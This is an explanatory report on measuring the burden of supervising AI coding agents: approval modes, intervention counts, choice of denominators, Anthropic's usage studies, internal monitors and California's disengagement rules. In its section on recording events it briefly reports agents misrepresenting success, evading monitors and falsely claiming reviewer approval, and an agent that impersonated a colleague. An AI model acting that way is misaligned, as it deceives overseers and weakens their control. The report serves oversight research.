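# Measuring what it costs people to supervise AI agents

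## What supervising an agent involves

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal in ordinary language, works out steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. A chatbot can only answer in text, but an agent built on the same kind of language model can also run commands, change files, search the web or send messages, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Software developers have adopted agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used them, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that found 59% did. Much of the research on supervising agents therefore concerns code.

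Somebody still has to answer for what an agent does, and this supervisor is often its user. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, argue that users hand over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to reach the goal, and its plan or actions can drift from what the user meant. The time, attention, interruption and correction involved in catching that drift make up the oversight burden. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agent developers largely judge success by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter, so this burden easily goes unmeasured.

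### One task from instruction to accepted result

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a popular coding agent, gives an example. A developer types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should). Claude Code might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Everything from the instruction until the agent stops is one turn.

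None of those six steps needs a person, but the work around them takes people's attention. Claude Code logs every message, tool use and result. The table lists each demand on the supervisor with the trace it would leave in such a log.

| Point in the task | What the supervisor does | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Writes standing instructions for the project; chooses which actions need approval | Nothing of the time spent |
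| Instruction | Works out what to ask for and how much to spell out | The message as sent |
| Plan | Reads the agent's proposed approach; accepts it or asks for changes | The plan and the reply |
| Permission prompt (a request to approve one action) | Reads the command and judges its effects | Whether the action went ahead |
| Work in progress | Watches, waits or does something else | A user stop, if the supervisor halts or redirects the agent |
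| Agent question (the agent pauses to ask something) | Recalls the task and answers | The question and the answer |
| Review | Reads the changed code and tries the program | Often nothing |
| Correction | Sends the agent back, or repairs the code by hand | The new message, but not the work by hand |
| Afterwards | Adds a standing instruction so that the fault does not recur | Nothing of the time spent |

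In real tasks, people go through these points more than once. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from an older scheme by Sheridan, who studied people in charge of autopilots and industrial robots and divided the job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Their version for coding agents has seven stages, which are plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (such as reusable instructions). They had shown participants Sheridan's scheme before the drawing exercise, so the similarity between the two schemes is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven stages are still a serviceable checklist, though "wait" is awkward to measure. A ten-minute wait takes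 ten minutes of the developer's time if they watch the screen and perhaps very little if they do something else, so anyone timing supervision has to find out which they did.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can supervise an agent by approving its actions beforehand, watching it work, or reviewing what it did afterwards. Most people combine the three, and the agent's settings strongly influence how much of each they do.

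Approval can cover a single command, a whole plan or an entire class of actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the options in Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In plan mode, it explores and writes a proposal, which the developer must approve before the agent edits any source code. Another mode allows file edits without asking, for people who would rather read the changes later. In auto mode, a second AI model checks actions in place of the person and blocks those it classes as risky. This is a form of auto-approve, a setting under which the agent acts without asking a person about each action. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode. A developer who leaves it on may see hardly any prompts, and their only real act of approval is accepting the setting.

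Researchers divide the work of supervision differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Passi and Singh's three practices are steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. They count configuring the agent as steering and a mid-task pause for approval as monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) splits the preparation into setting limits on the agent and planning the task with it.

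Studies differ on how much developers watch agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched. On production software, these developers mostly gave agents small jobs, which one developer said took a few dozen seconds to a minute, so there was little to watch. A year later, 57% of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%); only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Longer tasks, different samples or the way the researchers asked the question might explain the gap between the two studies. Both rely on developers' own accounts of their behavior.

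Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows in more detail what a supervisor looks for. They followed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks, such as labeling each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot planted) or "swing" (foot in the air). The lead researcher, Ryo, had a quick check for this task. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so two lines tracing the leg tips should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it can miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The check can miss this because the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

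Dhanorkar's developers talked about review afterwards more than any other form of supervision. Another of the laboratory's tasks shows how it can fail. The agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly's track to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the run passed. The team found that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they went back over how the agent had reached it.

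Checking an agent's steps as well as its answer takes far longer than checking the answer alone. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce a one-line answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read it.

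### The work that logs miss

Much supervision happens before the agent starts. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the file of standing instructions was the most important asset in a project and needed constant upkeep. Another kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the defaults. Many prepared the task itself by drafting specifications, cutting large jobs into pieces they could test separately, or writing the few crucial lines of code themselves to guide the agent. They did this to reduce later review and repair, but they often could not tell in advance how much detail was enough.

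The biologists also argued over how much detail to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test because the scientist would already have done the thinking. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse on the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more computation. If timing starts when the developer presses Enter, a carefully prepared task will seem to take little time to supervise, because the preparation isn't counted.

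Developers also have work to do after the agent stops. Each time they ask for a fix, the agent may alter code elsewhere, so Dhanorkar's interviewees felt they had to read everything again. They also found it slow to read code they had not written. One who wanted a trivial change, such as a different font size, spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how the program worked.

The developers responded by taking shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work. One shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". A review like this could take as long as an expert's and leave the same record.

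Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, where money and computing limits hardly constrained them. The interviewers also asked explicitly about work before, during and after the agent's run, which shaped the categories they found. The study is good evidence that these kinds of work exist, but it does not estimate how common they are or how long they take.

### Bainbridge and the operator's two jobs

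This division of labour existed in engineering long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of process plants and aircraft cockpits automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operator, who had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Taking over is hard for someone who has only been monitoring. Manual skills decay without use, and so does knowledge, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over from a failing automatic system doesn't have that time. Takeovers also call for more skill than average, because they usually happen when something unusual has gone wrong.

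Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display that rarely changes. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Management can make operators keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer has the job because it can decide faster and consider more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

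Not all of this applies to coding agents. A developer who opens unfamiliar code to make a small change is in much the same position as the operator without a warm-up. But a chemical process keeps changing while the operator thinks, whereas finished code usually does not. Bainbridge concluded that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and on that reasoning reviewing code at leisure should suit people better than watching an agent live. However, 69% of Wu's respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced, and the resulting queue puts reviewers back under time pressure.

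### Five parts of the burden

A usable measurement needs a list of costs that neither overlap nor leave much out. Five will do for most purposes.

Direct time is the minutes a person spends instructing the agent, approving its actions, answering its questions, watching it and reading its results. Interruption is the harm to the supervisor's other work when an agent draws them away from it, including the time they need to refocus afterwards. Mental effort is how demanding the work is while the person is supervising. Correction is fixing faulty work, either by hand or by giving the agent further instructions and reviewing the result again. Meta-work is work on managing agents in general, such as writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking that the monitors run.

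Four of the five components can be added together in minutes. Suppose a task takes six minutes of direct time and four of correction, and the developer loses three more getting back into other work. Suppose also that an hour spent on standing instructions serves thirty tasks, which adds two minutes to each. The task then takes fifteen minutes of a person's time, but measuring only the direct time would give six.

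Time spent doesn't measure mental effort, and one can fall while the other rises. In Wu's survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half the sample reported both. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was most often rated this way, at 59%. A team that measured only hours would record a clear gain here and miss the mental effort.

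Meta-work is the easiest part to forget, because it belongs to no single task. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows one operator of one software platform. Trying out the program before release worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, monitoring and automatic recovery, which the operator knew about only through reports from other software. Additional monitors helped, but the operator could not assume their output was correct either. This is a single case, but the mechanism is fairly general, because somebody has to check each monitor that saves a person some watching.

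Other writers divide supervision differently. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, uses "oversight burden" more narrowly, for the effort to review, validate, repair and integrate what an AI system produces, and treats cognitive overload as a second burden. That column draws on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. They questioned engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, before today's agents, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Their term includes directing, which Gəruslu's leaves out. Neither source treats interruption as a separate part, so a total under either term will not match a total across all five parts.

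### Why cost means little without detection

Suppose two supervisors each receive 100 permission prompts, five of them for dangerous commands. The first approves every prompt after one second, finishes in under two minutes and catches none of the dangerous commands. The second spends 30 seconds on each prompt, finishes in 50 minutes and catches four. Measured only by time, the first does about 30 times better. But the detection rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a supervisor catches, is zero for the first and 80% for the second.

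People drift towards approving prompts with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped in among them, in a comparison that favoured the company's own automatic check. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. Time per prompt is also ambiguous, because it can fall when the tool improves or when the supervisor stops reading.

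People who check one part of an agent's work carefully may not check the rest as carefully. Among the developers in Wu's survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Researchers who report a detection rate therefore have to specify the kind of error it covers. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a reviewer who compared final numbers against the tolerance would have caught wrong numbers but missed the wrong method every time.

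Calculating the rate also requires knowing how many errors there were to find, which nobody knows in everyday work. Testers can get around this by placing known faults, called seeded errors, in the agent's work. They can then tell when a supervisor has missed an error, which would otherwise look like a quick, low-effort approval.

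## Counting approvals, questions and stops

Interventions are the easiest part of the oversight burden to measure. An intervention is any human input during a task, such as approving or refusing an action, answering a question, stopping the agent or correcting it. A short script can count interventions because an agent's log records each permission prompt and the supervisor's choice, though not how closely the supervisor read the prompt. It is harder to decide what counts as one intervention and what to divide the total by, because those decisions can make the same two weeks of work look like a sharp rise or a sharp fall in supervision.

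### Which events to record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people supervise Claude Code and other agents, times each turn from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. A question differs from a stop in that the agent, rather than the user, acts first. If the script records exactly one ending for each turn, it won't count the same event as both a question and a stop.

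Classifying runs from real logs requires a fourth ending, for software failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, the system of five cooperating agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A script that looked only for a final answer would record all 26 as finished.

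Permission prompts pause the agent in the middle of a turn, so they need their own records, with the action requested, the time the prompt appeared, the reply and the time of the reply. The log should count approvals and refusals separately, because a refusal has much the same effect as a user stop, and with a 97% approval rate a combined count consists almost entirely of approvals. The log should also keep the permission settings for each turn. Otherwise, when a supervisor has approved a whole class of actions at once, readers could mistake the missing prompts for a sign that the agent needed less supervision.

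Approval counts have to come from the permission system's records, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and of evading monitors in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and a script that searched transcripts for "approved" would count those claims. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset that people without their own logs can use to test their counting rules.

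Agent questions overlap with permission prompts. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons Claude Code stopped itself, 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These look like permission prompts to the supervisor, but no setting forced the agent to ask. A workable rule is to count a pause as a permission prompt if the software imposed it and as an agent question if the agent chose it. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing passwords or access (12%). Labeling questions by reason is useful because a team could prevent many of that last group by setting up access beforehand.

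Users also stop agents for different reasons. In the same analysis, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of stops. In another 17%, they stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% they had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Counting every stop as a caught error would therefore overstate how many errors supervisors catch.

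The messages people send after a turn ends are the hardest to classify. "Now do the same for the other file" is a new instruction and "you edited the wrong file" is a correction, but a log stores both as user messages. Somebody has to read and label a sample, and preferably a second person labels the same messages to check how often the two agree.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a team approves every action by hand in one week and switches to auto-approve the next. The figures below are invented.

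| | Week A | Week B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Turns | 60 | 40 |
| Permission prompts | 400 | 0 |
| User stops | 3 | 4 |
| Stops per turn | 5% | 10% |
| Stops per task | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Prompts and stops per task | 40.3 | 0.4 |

Two correct calculations give opposite impressions of how much supervision the agent needed. Stops per turn double, which makes it look as if the agent needed twice as much correction, but interventions per task fall by 99%, which makes it look as if supervision had almost ended.

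The rate doubled because week B had one more stop and 20 fewer turns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for percentages that Anthropic also uses for its stop rates, is about 2% to 14% for week A and 4% to 23% for week B. Reliably telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate would take more than 400 turns in each week, and even more if a few people account for most of the stops.

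The fall in interventions comes almost entirely from the change of settings, but its size also depends on leaving out ordinary messages. Each turn begins with one. Apart from the ten that opened new tasks each week, the team sent 50 follow-up messages in week A and 30 in week B. If these also count as interventions, the totals per task become 45.3 and 3.4, and the fall is about thirteenfold instead of a hundredfold.

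Interventions per task should usually be the main figure, because it comes closest to measuring how much human input a finished piece of work requires. Calculating it takes some effort because logs rarely mark where a task begins and ends. Someone has to link turns to a ticket or a finished code change, and include the tasks that the team abandoned. People also give agents bigger tasks as they come to trust them, so a comparison over time needs tasks of similar difficulty.

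The number of stops per turn helps show how often people redirect an agent while it works, but it rises when turns get longer. If a supervisor has a 5% chance of stopping the agent in any 45 seconds of work, the rate will be 5% for 45-second turns and 9.75% for 90-second turns, even though the supervisor's behavior is the same.

Sessions are easy to find in a log, but their length depends on the developer's habits. One developer keeps a session open all day, while another starts a new one for every job. Splitting every session in two would halve the number of interventions per session without changing the work.

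An agent-hour is an hour of work by one agent, so three agents working side by side for an hour make three. This unit suits comparisons between people who run different numbers of agents. The clock should run only while an agent is working. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, warns that a clock left running while an agent sits idle makes a supervisor's night at home look like a delay. It can also make an agent seem to need less intervention than it does. Four interventions in two hours of work is a rate of two per agent-hour, but if the agent then waits 16 hours for a reply and the clock keeps running, the rate drops to 0.2. The rate also depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, and switching it on could more than double a team's interventions per agent-hour with no change in what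 anyone did.

Dividing the number of interventions by the number of actions is the easiest choice, but often the worst. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. One intervention then gives a rate of 1.25% instead of 5%, so the agent looks more independent because it struggled. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 steps reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 agent actions, so a count of actions without human help would rank it among the more autonomous runs.

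### Anthropic's February 2026 study

The fullest published counts come from the February study, which drew on two sources. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. Each call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions. The second source was Claude Code, a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software work, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so Claude classified them, and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

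The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, which fits what the developers interviewed at Microsoft had said about small jobs. Only the longest turns changed much. The threshold for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the decline could be due to new users, who doubled the user base between January and mid-February, and to people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. A team that reports only its average turn length would miss these long turns, in which an agent can get furthest before anyone checks.

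The best-known result is that people use full auto-approve more as they gain experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also stop the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so seldom need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

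That explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce similar counts. Beginners can redirect the agent by refusing a permission prompt, which the stop rate doesn't count, so redirection may rise less than the stop rate does. Anthropic says that experienced users may take on harder tasks. If their turns are also longer, some of the rise comes from the arithmetic effect described above.

Selection could also affect the auto-approve figures, which cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would separate learning from selection better than comparing people with different amounts of experience.

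The default setting has also changed since then. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise, so auto-approve was usually a deliberate choice. Sessions now start in auto mode, and a high rate may only mean that people kept the default, so an auto-approve rate from late 2026 can't be used to extend the curve from February.

In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification and users stopped it more often as tasks became more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as plan mode affect the count. Answering questions is also work for the supervisor.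 An agent that asks more and is stopped less may have replaced one kind of intervention with another, so the two counts should be reported together.

Data from other companies' software show the same pattern. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanations are that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users who grant agents more independence.

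"Involved" is a loose measure. When researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was, for instance when the text it was processing contained a person's message. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper limits. People may also have reviewed the results later in a customer's own system, where Anthropic couldn't see them, which would raise the true figures. Because the percentages are based on tool calls, one long task with hundreds of file edits counts as much as hundreds of short ones. The 20-point gap is decent evidence that people supervise individual steps less closely on complex work, but it does not measure the total supervision a complex task receives.

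The whole study covers only one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and its classifications cannot separate real work from tests. Many of the riskiest-looking actions were probably security evaluations. Software is also unusually easy to check, since people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

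### Interventions among Anthropic's own staff

The study also reports that among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of a falling burden than the stop rates are, because it includes a measure of results. Fewer interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention, but that is a less likely explanation when success also rises. The intervention figure still has the weakness of all session averages, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

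*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), an earlier staff study, used a slightly different measure: the average number of human turns (messages from the person) per transcript. Across 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, this fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August. The average difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale over the same period, so easier work doesn't explain the fall. But the mix of work also changed. New features rose from 14% of usage to 37%, and people may write longer instructions for a new feature than for a small repair.

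The longest unbroken run of tool calls in each transcript also grew, from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. Anthropic summarizes this as Claude handling around 20 actions before it needs human input. But the figure averages only the longest run in each transcript, so the typical run between two messages must be shorter.

For August 2025, one study reports 4.1 human turns per transcript and the other reports 5.4 interventions per session. Both studies cover the same company and product, so the gap of about 30% probably comes from what each one counted. Because of this gap, the two studies can't be joined into a single decline from 6.2 to 4.1 to 3.3. Published intervention counts from different companies will differ by at least as much.

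### Interventions built into the workflow

Many agents outside coding stop because their designers built them to. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analyzed the 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 people who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five.

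The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems, 16 of which used fixed workflows. One agent prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. In another system, the agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out. Only one of the 20 could explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with rigorous automated checks.

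In a system like this, the workflow schedules each intervention. The person steps in at step eight whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the count would stay the same if the agent became twice as reliable. To learn how much help the agent needs, a team would have to record how often the person changes something at that point. For the same reason, the figure of ten steps can't be compared with the 21.2 tool calls from Anthropic's staff. Designers chose the ten-step limit, whereas the 21.2 was observed when people were free to step in at any time.

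Pan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence of how builders work rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even in a random sample, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 points either way with 60 answers, and this sample came largely from conference audiences, an online course and professional networks. The survey closed in October 2025, so it predates most of the agents now in use.

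### When software does the first check

When agents make enough decisions, people see only what a monitoring system passes to them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how well they oversee their internal agents. A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives Anthropic's oversight figures. One monitor checks actions before agents carry them out. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

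So people read roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. That is little human work for a very large amount of agent activity, but the figures don't show whether it is enough. The block rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses things, and decisions are such small units that almost any rate per decision will look tiny. The 50 transcripts may also be all that the reviewers have time to read. To interpret these counts, an outsider would need to know how many of the 21,000 blocks were mistakes and how many dangerous actions got through.

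The figures also cover a different layer of supervision from interventions per session. When an engineer stops an agent halfway through a job, that counts as an intervention but not as one of the monitor's blocks. A company could therefore cut its escalations to zero while its engineers still spent all day correcting agents.

### What went wrong with disengagements per mile

The same problem arose earlier with self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require every company testing them to report each year how many miles its cars had driven autonomously and how often the autonomous mode had disengaged. The ratio of the two seems to rank the companies.

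The number of disengagements a company reported depended heavily on its test drivers. Under the old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that safe operation required someone to switch it off. Yet the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the department dropped the requirement, describes it as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would therefore report a higher rate, and look less safe, than one that told them to wait, even if the cars were identical. Counts of user stops have the same flaw, because an attentive supervisor stops an agent more often.

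Miles were a poor denominator too, since a mile of empty highway counted the same as a mile of downtown traffic. The rule also covered only vehicles on testing permits, which drove about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies with a deployment permit never had to file disengagement reports. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Remote workers can also guide a driverless car while it stays in autonomous mode, and that help would not have counted as a disengagement.

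The DMV ended the requirement on April 28, 2026, saying that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers had collectively opposed a plan to expand disengagement reporting, and the department accepted their argument that other measures were more directly connected to safety. The manufacturers had an interest in this outcome, but the criticism of the old count is still valid.

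California now asks companies for several narrower counts. They report system failures, which are malfunctions that make a human driver take over, and immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. For each immobilization, they report how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Companies testing cars also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 meters per second at more than 5 meters per second squared for half a second or longer, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies with deployed vehicles now have to report too, although not on braking. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set August 26 as the start of monthly reporting and September 30 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

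A team counting user stops could use most of this design by recording why each stop happened, how long it held up the work and what harm it prevented or failed to prevent. The hard-braking rule is the most useful model because sensor readings alone determine when it applies. Under the rule on system failures, the company still has to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or just to be careful.

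## Measuring time, interruption and mental effort

A two-second approval and a twenty-minute correction each add one to a count of interventions. Measuring the burden on supervisors requires knowing how long each intervention took, how it affected their other work and how hard they had to think. Time is the easiest of these to measure, although people's estimates of how much time AI saves them have proved badly wrong.

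### Logs, screen recordings and self-reports

Logs are the easiest timings to get because they already exist. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tried this approach with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counts only once, even if the person was working with several agents, so parallel sessions don't inflate the total.

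Suppose a developer types a one-line reply at 10:02, then reads the agent's code from 10:10 to 10:35 without typing anything. The method records ten minutes for the reply and nothing for the reading. Shorter windows would reduce the overcount for the reply but would still miss the reading. The method may also miss a click to approve a permission prompt, because it isn't a typed message. It can therefore record less time for someone who reviews code carefully than for someone who sends many short messages.

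To measure how much time agents saved, METR had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then divided that by the time from the logs. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats them as a soft upper bound, partly because people give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The model's estimates also typically differed from 34 human estimates by a factor of two or three. Measuring oversight burden requires only the minutes people spent, which don't depend on the model's estimates.

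Company-wide records cover more people in less detail. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries, and found that review times rose after firms adopted agents. Timestamps like these are good for detecting changes across many firms but less useful for measuring the time spent on a single review, because someone may have spent only ten minutes on a code change that stayed open overnight.

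Screen recordings can show when developers are reading, which logs miss. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), programmers watched 143 hours of other developers at work and labeled what they were doing to within about ten seconds, with separate labels for writing a prompt, waiting for the output, reading it and cleaning up code after accepting it. When the screen was still, the labelers had to guess whether the developer was thinking or had left the room. The labels probably understate how much correcting developers did, because the labelers started with the shorter recordings and developers often didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review.

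Asking people how many minutes they spent works better than one might expect. In that study, the measured slowdown from AI was 25% when the researchers timed tasks from recordings and 24% when they used the developers' own reports for the same tasks. This suggests that the errors in the reports were similar with and without AI, which is what a comparison needs. It doesn't prove that each report was accurate, because if everyone overstated their time by 10% in both conditions, the percentage would be the same.

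A team can time every session from logs and record a small sample to correct the log times. If the logs show 40 minutes for sessions that last 60 on the recordings, the team can multiply its other log times by 1.5, as long as the sampled sessions resemble the rest. Sessions with heavy review need a separate correction because logs miss the most time there.

### METR's 2025 trial

The developers in those recordings took part in a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and models that are now several generations old.

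Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers could report their minutes well enough for a fair comparison but were wrong about the direction of the effect, probably because they had to estimate how long the same task would have taken the other way, which nobody observed. Their forecasts for individual tasks distinguished long jobs from short ones reasonably well, with correlations of around 0.6. A supervisor's answer to "how long did you spend checking this?" therefore deserves more trust than the answer to "how much time did the agent save you?"

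The trial also shows why tasks need a difficulty rating. The raw averages put the slowdown at 34%. By chance, though, the tasks assigned to AI were somewhat harder, since developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of that time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 gives the 19% slowdown. Anyone comparing two ways of supervising agents can use the same equation if they collect a forecast for each task before assigning it.

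In the recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or roughly eleven and five minutes of a two-hour task. They also spent time writing prompts, were idle somewhat more often, and did less coding and searching for information themselves. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so some of the review produced nothing. One developer "wasted at least an hour" on an AI attempt before undoing it all and writing the code himself, and a measurement that started from the finished code would miss that time.

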